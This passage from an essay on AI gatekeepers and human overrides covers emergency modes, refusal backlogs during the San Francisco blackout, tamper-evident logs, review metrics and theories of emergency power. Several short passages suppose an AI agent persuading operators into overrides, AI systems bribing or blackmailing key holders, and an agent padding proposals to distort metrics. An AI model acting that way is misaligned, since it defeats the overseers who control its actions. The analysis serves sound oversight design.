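The emergency specification works in this example because the world model is too cautious. Suppose instead that the storm has damaged a joint on the remaining line, which can now carry only 380 megawatts. The model doesn't include the damage, so the verifier still puts the risk at one in 2,000. The reconnection then has a valid proof, so the emergency mode allows it, and the line fails.

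Looser limits help if an emergency has changed which risks are worth taking, but not if it has made the model wrong. A severe storm can do both.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for AI-controlled machines, that sensor noise, missing observations and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the world model, which is one reason it may fail in an emergency. They therefore recommend against treating the model as unquestionable truth, and want each component to report that its output is unknown or degraded when its assumptions fail. A gatekeeper could use such a report to lock the emergency mode, leaving the operator with the backup policy and the manual switches.

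Engineers could also verify the emergency mode against a separate, simpler model with wider margins for error. That would protect it from some faults in the main model, but the wider margins would lead to more refusals when refusals do the most harm. There doesn't seem to be a way to make the mode both permissive and independent of a detailed model.

### Reducing the demand for overrides

A gatekeeper that rarely refuses a safe action needs fewer overrides, so the quality of the override matters less. Pilots' trust in the F-16's Auto GCAS, for example, depended on keeping false alarms very low, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Test pilots also trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. Pilots liked that the recovery manoeuvre matched their training.

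Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch also increased trust. This suggests that an override and a low rate of false activations work well together, since pilots who know they can intervene have less reason to disable the system in advance. But the evidence is mainly pilots' opinions and includes no comparison of aircraft with and without an off switch.

The F-16 also has a looser mode built in. Pilots normally fly in "norm", which has adequate safety margins for most situations. For low-level flying they can choose "min", which shrinks the margins to avoid nuisance recoveries but gives less protection. Without this mode, a pilot would probably switch the whole system off. "Min" is close to the valley's emergency specification and has the same weakness, because it relies on the same terrain data with smaller margins.

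Auto GCAS can wait until a collision is nearly certain before acting, so it seldom interferes with a competent pilot. But a gatekeeper has to decide before the action happens, so its designers would need more accurate models and faster proof searches to get a similarly low rate of false refusals.

### When refusals arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose an agent proposes one action a second and the gatekeeper refuses 1% of them, rightly or wrongly. That makes 36 refusals an hour. If a careful review takes five minutes, one person can handle 12 an hour, so reviewing every refusal would keep three people fully occupied.

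Suppose that a storm triples the refusals to 108 an hour. The three reviewers still handle 36, so the backlog grows by 72 an hour. After 20 minutes, 24 refusals are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait 40 minutes, as long as the hospital's fuel lasts.

#### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo said in a filing with the CPUC, California's public utilities regulator, that its cars wait until somebody answers.

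The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout also produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director told a city hearing that the cars coped fairly well early on, and that the trouble came as the outage lasted into the evening and more cars requested help.

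ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stoppages, since Waymo's filing gives only 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

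The backlog also delayed city dispatchers, who called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once, but in a blackout hundreds of cars can send the same request within minutes. Staffing for the average number of requests works only if the requests are roughly independent, but an emergency makes them arrive together.

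A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could require releasing particular cars first. A reviewer who answers each request separately can't see that the order matters. The same would be true of refused actions on a grid, where one district may have to be restored before another.

Waymo solved the immediate problem with a stop. It paused the service at 6 pm, about 15 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo then changed the software to give its cars information about power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the terms used for the valley, this replaced many small releases with an amendment. Waymo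 had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

This is fairly similar to a gatekeeper, because a car that had low confidence stayed put until a person released it. But nobody had proved anything about the crossings, and the remote workers were responding to a car's query rather than overruling a refusal.

#### Planning for the queue

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help, but few companies will pay for enough people to handle a tripling of requests that happens once every few years.

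*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that when an AI agent's action needs human review, it can go ahead only if a qualified reviewer is available before the deadline. Otherwise the agent would have to wait in a safe state or stop, and the system would never approve the action automatically. An approval would also lapse if the situation or the rules changed before the agent acted, which matters if a request has spent forty minutes in a queue.

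This rule would have prevented unreviewed crossings in San Francisco, but Waymo's cars were already waiting, and the problem was that they waited in the middle of junctions. The rule works well only if the safe state is safe, so designers need to choose one that stays safe when the queue is long. A robotaxi could, for example, avoid entering the area once the queue passes a certain length.

A company with a long queue may also automatically approve requests with a low overall risk score, which can let through actions that should be blocked. Zabolotnii tested such a rule on 174 invented cases involving a coding agent. With the weights and threshold from a published example, it let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review, because good results on some checks made up for a failure on another. A score tuned with hindsight did as well as a rule requiring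 every check to pass. On another 124 cases, written blind by an AI model from a different company, the rule requiring every check to pass let through 35 of 79 bad actions, because it can't block an action for a fault that no check detects.

Grouping similar refusals seems safer than scoring them. If 24 refusals come from the model's assumption of still air, one engineer can check the wind and amend the model once, and the verifier can then recheck all 24. This works only if the gatekeeper reports the reason for each refusal in a form that software can sort.

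## How should overrides be logged and reviewed?

Anyone can rerun the proof checker on a certified action years later, but an override has no proof, so its reviewer depends on what somebody recorded at the time. That record should contain enough for someone who wasn't involved to judge the decision, and somebody has to read it.

### What a record should contain

Software can record much of this automatically. When He and Yu's prototype broker refuses a change, it writes a signed record of the check that failed, the reason and the time. When it attempts a change, it records the start, the end, the result and a fingerprint of the target's state afterwards. It also marks the certificate as used before changing the target, so that a record of the attempt survives a crash. He and Yu simulated 25 crashes during or just after a change, and the recovery program recorded the outcome correctly every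 time.

The published record formats have no field for who overrode a refusal or why. He and Yu don't list what an override's record should contain. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework for AI agents, proposes logging whether a person approved, modified or denied each high-impact action, and keeping every version of the policy rules. For a gatekeeper, the record should also include whatever the AI agent told the operator, in case the agent talked the operator into the override.

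Here is a specimen entry for the valley's reconnection, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,117, on 14 January at 18:17 |
| Blocked action | Reconnect 60 megawatts, putting 460 on a line rated for 400 |
| Gatekeeper's reason | No proof under 1 in 100,000. Best bound 1 in 2,000. Worst case: still air |
| State the gatekeeper saw | 400 megawatts on the line, no wind data. World model version 212, specification version 38 |
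| Ground for the override | Hospital generator runs out of fuel at 18:42. Fuel lorry due at 18:55 |
| Evidence outside the model | Control-room gauge shows a cold wind of 50 km/h |
| Permitted alternatives | Swapping 2 megawatts: switches can't isolate the hospital. Cutting 60 megawatts elsewhere: no time to warn people on home ventilators |
| Agent's advice | Recommended release. Full transcript attached |
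| Who decided | Operator 31 and duty manager 8, each with a personal key |
| Scope | This reconnection only, if the line carries 400 megawatts or less beforehand |
| Expiry | Release lapses at 18:22 if unused. Overload ends by 18:38 |
| Backup policy | Tolerates the overload until 18:38, then disconnects the district |
| Outcome (entry 4,131, next day) | Line stayed below its temperature limit. Lorry arrived at 18:53. No known injuries |

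Twenty minutes of mains power lets the hospital turn off its generator, so the remaining fuel lasts until about 19:00 instead of 18:42. A reviewer can work this out from the log entry and question its weakest part, the decision not to cut power to another district.

The operator has to write only the ground for the override, the outside evidence and the alternatives. The software can fill in everything else, which matters when only forty minutes of fuel remain. Suspensions and amendments also need log entries, including brief ones like the Arbitrum council's temporary rule change.

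### What a tamper-evident log can and can't show

A company that regrets an override has a reason to edit the record. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

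hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If somebody later changes the wind reading in entry 4,117, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 4,118. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute the fingerprints of entry 4,118 and every entry after it.

Someone who controls the log's computer could do that in seconds, so the chain alone isn't enough. The control room should regularly send the latest fingerprint to outsiders, such as a regulator and a neighbouring grid operator. If it does this every hour, a forger has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. The outside copies also show when the log's last few entries are missing, because the shortened log would otherwise look complete.

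He and Yu's broker signs each record, so nobody without the key can alter one. But the published database layout doesn't link the records, so somebody with access to the database could delete one without leaving a gap. He and Yu deal with this by assuming that the log is append-only, meaning that people can add entries but never change or remove them.

Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written. At Fukushima, a tamper-evident log would have preserved the description of the first seawater injection as a test run. The chain also can't show that the wind gauge was working, that the stated reason was the real one, or that no operator closed a switch by hand without recording it. Meters on the line would help with the last problem, because a reviewer could compare their readings with the log.

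### Reporting deadlines in other industries

American nuclear plants have the strictest rules relevant to overrides. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a plant to notify the NRC within an hour if it uses its emergency right to depart from its technical specifications. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report worsening conditions, how well its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. It must also keep a line open if the NRC asks. The rules for newer reactor types, also in eCFR, set the same one-hour deadline.

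A written report must follow within 60 days. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it to be clear to readers who know nuclear plants but not the one involved. The report must include the causes and circumstances of human errors, the safety consequences, corrective actions and earlier similar events at the plant. It must also include other systems that could have done the job of those that failed, and a contact for questions. The NRC says the reports help the emergency response and feed operating experience back into plants.

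Plants very rarely make such departures. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* uses data from 2000 to 2022 to estimate 0.005 notifications per reactor per year, or one per reactor every 200 years. Automatic or manual trips of the reactor protection system lead to about 90 times as many notifications. In the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), staff asked the commissioners to drop several kinds of notification to save money but left this one unchanged.

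Reviewing each case this thoroughly is practical because there are so few. The NRC estimates that a plant would spend 80 hours on a written report about a different kind of event, the transport of a contaminated person to hospital. If the valley's operators overrode their gatekeeper five times a day and each report took as long, the reports would occupy 50 people full-time.

Chemical plants and refineries bypass their automatic safety systems far more often, mostly for testing and repairs. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires plants to authorise each bypass, display it to operators and record it in a log. A plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For example, a worker might stand beside a tank and watch its level while technicians replace the sensor. The plant must also set limits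 on the bypass, such as a maximum duration, but it chooses the number of hours itself.

The time limit matters because time in bypass adds almost directly to the chance that protection is missing when it is needed. If a shutdown system fails 1% of the times it is needed, and the plant bypasses it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, protection is missing about 2% of the times it is needed. Such a bypass is closer to a suspension than to an override. The valley's operators could still adopt the compensating measure by sending an engineer to watch the hot line, with authority to order the district disconnected.

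The EU AI Act is less demanding. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must name the people who verified a match. For other systems, it doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident or to give the reasons for an override, and it doesn't require each override to be reviewed. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight. Six months seems short, since American nuclear plants must report events discovered up to three years after they happened.

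### Logs that nobody could review

Hospitals have the longest experience with allowing exceptions as long as they are logged, and the results are discouraging. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff used the hospital's form of break-glass access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception.

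Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the log was also useless for catching misuse, because it was huge and most of the reasons were predefined or uninformative. A nurse looking up a neighbour out of curiosity could pick the same reason as one treating a patient. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a report from a Norwegian computer science department, similarly showed that a large hospital couldn't check all its logged extensions of access rights, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

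Riksrevisjonen, Norway's Auditor General, examined four hospital trusts and found no systematic checks on staff access to patient records. In two of the four, employees had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. When staff share logins, actions can be logged under the wrong person's name, so the specimen entry relies on personal keys.

Most of these staff were probably doing their jobs under rules that didn't fit the work. The few informative reasons in the log gave Røstad and Edsberg starting points for meeting staff's needs without exceptions. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), later recommended basing permissions on how care actually proceeds. The equivalent for a gatekeeper is to fix whatever causes most overrides, leaving few enough to review properly.

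The hospitals' lists of predefined reasons also suggest how to design the override form. The gatekeeper's reason for refusing should be recorded in a fixed format that software can sort. Operators should explain the override in a sentence of their own, because people given a menu tend to pick whatever is quickest.

### Judging an override afterwards

After an override, nobody sees what would have happened if the block had stood. In the valley, the hospital kept its power and the line held, but this is very weak evidence about the risk. The line would have held 99.95% of the time if the probability of failure was one in 2,000, and 99.999% of the time if it was one in 100,000, so reviewers can't tell from one success which probability is right. A failure would be more informative, since it is 50 times as likely under the higher risk, but the operator could still have been right to prefer that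 risk to a certain loss of power at the hospital.

Engineers can recover part of the missing information by running the verifier again with more computing time and the wind that sensors measured along the line. If it now proves that the risk was under the risk limit, the block was probably wrongful. If it proves that the risk was far above that limit, the operator was lucky that the line held. Engineers can also check how close the line came to its temperature limit, which is more informative than knowing only that it held.

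Reviewers should also examine blocks that operators let stand, because otherwise operators will learn that letting a block stand never gets them into trouble. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks, operators left 892 in place, one of them wrongful. A random sample of 50 of those 892 has only about a 6% chance of including the wrongful block, so reviewers should start with blocks that people complained about or that left customers without power for a long time.

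Knowing the outcome of a decision also distorts judgement of it. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky operation. Participants rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. This *outcome bias* would lead reviewers to judge the same override more favourably if it happened to turn out well.

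The log can reduce the bias because it records the outcome in a separate entry. Before learning what happened, reviewers would read the 18:17 entry and write down whether they would have approved the release. This won't work if the override blacked out the valley, since everyone nearby would know. The operator could then ask engineers from another region to judge the real case mixed in with several invented ones.

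### Punishment and candour

Operators who expect punishment for a bad outcome may let a wrongful block stand because the blame then falls on the gatekeeper. If they do override it, they may log a reason that protects them instead of the real one. The prosecution of the Vanderbilt nurse showed hospital staff that criminal charges can follow an override.

Many industries have adopted an approach called *just culture*, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. It holds that organisations should punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. In an influential version, David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, added a middle category for people who drift into risky habits without recognising the risk, and recommended coaching them. In a related scheme, American pilots can generally avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten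 days to a programme run by NASA.

Overrides are always deliberate, because an operator who releases a blocked action knows that the gatekeeper refused it. A rule that forgives only inadvertent violations therefore doesn't protect operators who override it. The reviewer has to ask whether a competent operator with the same information could reasonably have made the same decision.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that someone, usually a manager or prosecutor who knows the outcome, draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct afterwards, so who draws it matters more than where it lies. This is a strong objection because it means outcome bias can return when that person decides what was reckless. Other critics have the opposite worry, that just culture lets professionals excuse each other while the people they harmed get no answer. A company's promise of just culture also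 doesn't bind the courts.

It seems best to base discipline for overrides on conduct that a reviewer can check without knowing the outcome. Operators would be protected if they stayed within their authority, recorded an honest reason and reported on time, even if the line failed. The company would punish only false entries, hidden overrides and the use of borrowed keys. This rule leaves managers with fewer distinctions to draw afterwards. It would still protect some poor judgement, which the company can address by retraining operators or withdrawing their power to override.

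### What reviewers could measure

Khan and colleagues suggest monitoring how often agents escalate actions to people and how often people override the system, but an override rate alone is hard to interpret. The table applies the earlier formula to four situations, assuming that reviewers uphold exactly the overrides that reversed a wrongful block.

| Situation | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful blocks overridden | Correct blocks overridden | Overrides per 1,000 blocks | Share upheld |
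|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% |
| Gatekeeper blocks more safe actions | 10% | 90% | 10% | 180 | 50% |
| Agent becomes more persuasive | 1% | 95% | 40% | 406 | 2% |
| Operators become afraid to override | 1% | 50% | 2% | 25 | 20% |

Overrides rise in both the second and third rows. If the share of overrides upheld also rises, the gatekeeper has probably become worse, and engineers should examine the model. If the share falls, either the operators have become careless or the agent has learned to persuade them, and the transcripts should show which. In the last row, operators miss half the wrongful blocks even though both measures appear to have improved. Only a check of the blocks that operators did not override would reveal this.

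The override rate also depends on how many actions the agent proposes. An agent that submits thousands of proposals that are sure to be blocked makes the rate look low. Reviewers should therefore also report the number of overrides per week.

Time to closure, the time from an override to the end of its review, shows whether reviewers are keeping up. With five overrides a week and a 60-day average, about 43 cases are open at any time. If the average rises, operators may repeat a mistake dozens of times before anyone tells them. A falling average is a good sign only if reviewers still reverse some decisions, because the quickest way to close a case is to approve it without reading it.

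The share of overrides that lead to an amendment can rise because the organisation is learning from them or because each override loosens the rules a little, so reviewers should count amendments that loosen the limits separately from those that tighten them. If many overrides are upheld but few lead to amendments, operators are repeatedly fixing the same fault by hand.

The right correction after an upheld override depends on why the gatekeeper refused, so the override shouldn't directly become a standing rule, such as one that lets the line carry 460 megawatts in a storm. If the search ran out of time, engineers can give it more computing power or store the proof they found afterwards. If the model was wrong, they should correct the faulty part, in this case by feeding it wind readings from along the line. If the specification ignored the hospital, the panel that sets the limits should decide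 on the change, because it is a judgement about whose risk counts. If the checker failed, neither the model nor the specification needs changing.

Before an amendment takes effect, engineers can replay old refusals from the log through the changed gatekeeper. Suppose 12 of last year's 40 refusals would now pass. If reviewers had judged any of those 12 to be rightly blocked, the amendment is probably too loose. The replay needs the exact state the gatekeeper evaluated and the model version it used, so the log has to record both for every refusal, including those that nobody overrode.

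## Does whoever can override hold the real authority?

A good log shows who overruled the gatekeeper and why, but it doesn't settle whether the designers who wrote the limits or the operator who can set them aside is in charge of the valley's grid. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave the best-known argument for the operator. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that a law can name who acts in an emergency but can't list in advance what will count as one or what it will require. Someone has to decide both, and the ordinary rules hold only as long as that person lets them.

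In the earlier example, operators released 108 of 1,000 blocked actions. By Schmitt's reasoning, the other 892 stayed blocked only because the operators chose not to release them, so the operators govern the grid, with the proofs serving as advice.

Among those who think that whoever can override the gatekeeper holds the real authority, some would remove the override and others would make sure that a human holds it. People who reject this view deny that a strictly limited power makes its holder sovereign.

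### No override for anyone

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that dangerous equipment, such as drones and DNA synthesis machines, should run only under "provable contracts", which are secure hardware devices that check a proof of compliance before allowing an action. The paper includes no emergency exception. Breaking a contract would be physically impossible, so the scheme doesn't rely on fear of punishment.

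Their main reason is that AI systems will probably be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so a small group with too much power becomes a target. Their example is nuclear weapons, whose launch rules depend on military personnel. For 15 years, they write, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US missiles was 00000000. They don't want an AI to hold such power either, so they would let precisely specified conditions determine when it is used.

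The argument gets stronger as gatekeepers spread. If proofs close every other route, attackers will concentrate on the people with keys. Suppose 500 sites have gatekeepers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody deceives or threatens the key holder into a harmful release. The chance of at least one such release in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. AI's success at persuading volunteers suggests that the true figure could be higher. An override also attracts pressure that nobody would otherwise apply, because an operator without a key can truthfully say so to a blackmailer, an employer or a minister.

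Tegmark and Omohundro propose two milder human powers, to amend and to stop. "Meta-contracts" would set the rules for changing other contracts, for example by a vote. A kill switch would make AI hardware depend on a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so the issuer could shut the hardware down by withholding them.

"Provably Safe Systems", by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, doesn't discuss cases where a gatekeeper causes harm by blocking an action. It argues that provable safety is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and a great deal of money, but a blocked action could leave a hospital without electricity, which is more than an inconvenience. It also argues, from a theorem of Kurt Gödel, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. A gatekeeper's refusal doesn't establish that such a violation is possible, because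 there may still be a proof that the gatekeeper failed to find.

Their design could also let attackers disable the equipment. Some of their hardware would erase its keys if its sensors detected tampering, and they acknowledge that an attacker might trigger this on purpose. Without an override, an attacker who can't open a gate can still keep it shut. This matters little for a DNA synthesiser, since a wrongly refused customer can usually wait a week, but a great deal for the valley. The case for having no override therefore seems convincing where waiting is safe and one wrongful release could be catastrophic, but weak where refusing can also kill people.

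### A human with the last word

A gatekeeper that nobody can overrule enforces choices its designers made, perhaps years earlier, on people who cannot appeal in time. If the hospital loses power because the limits didn't account for it, nobody present could have decided differently. An operator with an override can be questioned, dismissed or taken to court. On this view, a system without an override gives the designers authority over the valley without requiring them to answer for particular decisions.

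The English philosopher John Locke made a similar argument about laws in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought that because lawmakers can't foresee everything and applying a law rigidly can do harm, rulers needed a power to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against it. He called this power *prerogative*. In his example, officials may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. This resembles cutting power to one district to save the valley, which the valley's added-harm rule forbade.

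A gatekeeper built on Locke's principle would give its operator a broad override with hardly any procedure, provided the operator used it for the public good. The public would judge afterwards whether the operator had done so. Locke admitted that if a ruler abused prerogative and refused to give way, the people had no judge on earth and could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance.

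He also saw that good rulers could make the power more dangerous. People let them exceed the law because they use the freedom well, and their successors then claim the same freedom as a right. Similarly, if a control room operator makes twenty excellent overrides, the company may drop the second approver, and the next operator will inherit the looser rule.

The biggest weakness in this position is its assumption that the human will be accountable. Customers didn't choose the operator or the duty manager, and may never learn their names. Accountability also comes after the harm, so it does little to restrain someone who doesn't expect to still be there.

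### The locked cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain pounded on the door but couldn't get back in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that Lubitz had crashed it deliberately.

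Aviation authorities required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On the A320, crew members outside could type an emergency code that opened the door after a short delay, in case both pilots had collapsed. A pilot inside could override the code by moving a switch that disabled the keypad for several minutes. The designers had to choose between protecting the cockpit from a hijacker who forced the code out of a flight attendant and protecting the passengers from a pilot, and they chose the first. If the code had always worked, anyone who obtained it would have had final authority over the door.

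The Germanwings crash gives some support to all three positions. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provably compliant hardware include a plane that cannot be flown into buildings. A similar limit for mountains that neither pilot could switch off might have saved everyone on board. But Qantas flight 72 dived because its computers acted on false data, and a crew facing that fault needs to be able to take control from the computers. The Germanwings crash is also evidence against trusting any single human. Within days of it, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, although in 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks themselves.

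The time limit on the lock offered little protection because the pilot could use the switch again. A time limit restrains a power only if someone else must approve its renewal.

An override operator has less power than Lubitz, who controlled both the aircraft and the cockpit door. The operator can release only actions that the agent has proposed and the gatekeeper has refused. This limit protects the valley only if the operator can't also tell the agent what to propose.

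### Power with limits

The third position is that the authority of the holder of an exceptional power depends on how long the power lasts, who grants it and who can end it. Legal theorists have studied this in states of emergency, when governments gain extra powers.

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, a law-journal essay on terrorism, starts with the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that one or both consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, couldn't renew the term, and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman reports that Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the six-month rule. But the limits relied on a wider political order, and when it broke down in the first century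 BC, Sulla and Julius Caesar held the title without them.

Bruce Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" for modern states. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it isn't. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two or three months. Another two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and any later renewal 80%. The minority needed to end the emergency would therefore shrink over time.

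His rule for the first stage also works well for a gatekeeper. The executive acts alone only until the legislature can meet. Likewise, an operator should act alone only until the duty manager can reasonably be expected to answer the phone. The escalator also suits a suspension. Suppose a panel of ten votes on each renewal, and each member independently has a 90% chance of approving if the emergency is genuine and a 50% chance if it is over. The table shows how likely a suspension is to survive three votes.

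| Votes needed at each renewal | Emergency still genuine | Emergency already over |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then 6, then 6 | 99.5% | 5.4% |
| 6, then 7, then 8 | 92% | 0.4% |

The escalator is about 15 times better at ending a stale suspension, but it also ends 8% of the ones that are still needed. These figures again assume independence, which is doubtful. The escalator also doesn't help with a single release, which is over in seconds. The Roman rule against appointing oneself is more useful there, so if there is time, one person should request the override and another should grant it.

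Another proposal would leave the rule intact and let officials break it. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that officials may act outside the law if they believe it necessary to protect the public from a calamity, provided they openly admit what they have done. The public then decides whether to approve their actions or hold them responsible. Because the law does not change, the emergency leaves no precedent that later officials can use. Ackerman objects that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness during a panic may try to prolong the panic. A later essay, *Extra Legality and the Ethic of Political Responsibility*, answers the charge of lawlessness by arguing that such officials must accept the possible consequences.

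This idea is hard to build into a gatekeeper, because nobody can disobey a block that physically cannot be defeated. The valley would need a manual switch behind a seal, with a rule against using it. An operator who broke the seal would have to report it at once, and a public body would ratify the act or punish it. Yoshida's seawater decision at Fukushima would have failed the reporting requirement, because he hid it. The public's judgement would also be open to outcome bias, and fear of punishment might keep operators from breaking the seal.

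| Theorist | Who may set the rule aside | Main check | Gatekeeper on the same principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | Whoever can, in fact, decide | None in law | The operator can release or suspend anything |
| Locke | The ruler, for the public good | The people's judgement | A broad override with a test of purpose |
| Ackerman | The executive, briefly, then only with growing majorities | The power lapses by default | A short release by one person, with harder renewals |
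| Gross | An official who breaks the law openly | Approval or punishment afterwards | No override, but a sealed manual switch |

Ackerman's version seems the best fit for gatekeepers in general, because it doesn't rely on good character or on people judging fairly once they know the outcome. It also partly answers Schmitt, since a person whose power lapses in twenty minutes unless others extend it decides on the exception only in a weak sense. Schmitt could reply that the operator will ignore the time limit in a severe enough crisis, but a gatekeeper can enforce that limit more reliably than a constitution can enforce one on a president.

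### What emergency powers have done to governments

About 90% of the world's constitutions have explicit rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Yet Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition of their working paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

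The bigger question is what causes the erosion. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 country-years are troubled, and democracy erodes in 10% of the troubled years and 2% of the calm ones, whether or not the government declares an emergency. If governments declare emergencies in half of the troubled years and an eighth of the calm ones, democracy would erode in 6% of emergency years and 3% of the others. Emergencies would appear to double the risk even though they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for the troubles they can measure, but a leader's intention to seize power is hard to measure.

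*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law-review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy mostly by strengthening the state's coercive apparatus and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers. But some leaders have clearly used emergencies for their own ends. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, an article about the 2019 emergency at the US border, Lührmann and Rooney cite Turkey as an example, which international observers no longer consider democratic. They add that American democracy is much more robust.

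Annual deadlines haven't kept American national emergencies short, because renewal is easy. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do without anyone else's consent. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Dozens of national emergencies remain in force, and presidents have kept renewing one about Iran since 1979. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress vote on every renewal. Emergencies would then end by default, much as they do under Ackerman's escalator.

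Emergency powers are an imperfect comparison for gatekeeper overrides, because a president who declares an emergency may gain power over political opponents and a better chance of staying in office, while a grid operator who overrides a gatekeeper gains neither. The evidence therefore applies more to a government or company that controls hundreds of gatekeepers than to one operator. Expiry rules probably carry over better, because people leave safeguards switched off out of convenience as well as ambition.

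### The dispute over Claude's limits

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought with the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) over who may lift an AI's restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits were partly in the contract and partly in safeguards Anthropic had built into Claude. Nobody had formally proved anything about these limits.

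The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account from a court filing. In that account, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, then insisted in September on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days on 24 February 2026 to accept the department's wording.

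Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that his company had been the first to put such models on the government's classified networks. He argued that some mass surveillance, such as buying detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He also thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In an interview two days later, he called on Congress to set the limits, according to The Singju Post (2026).

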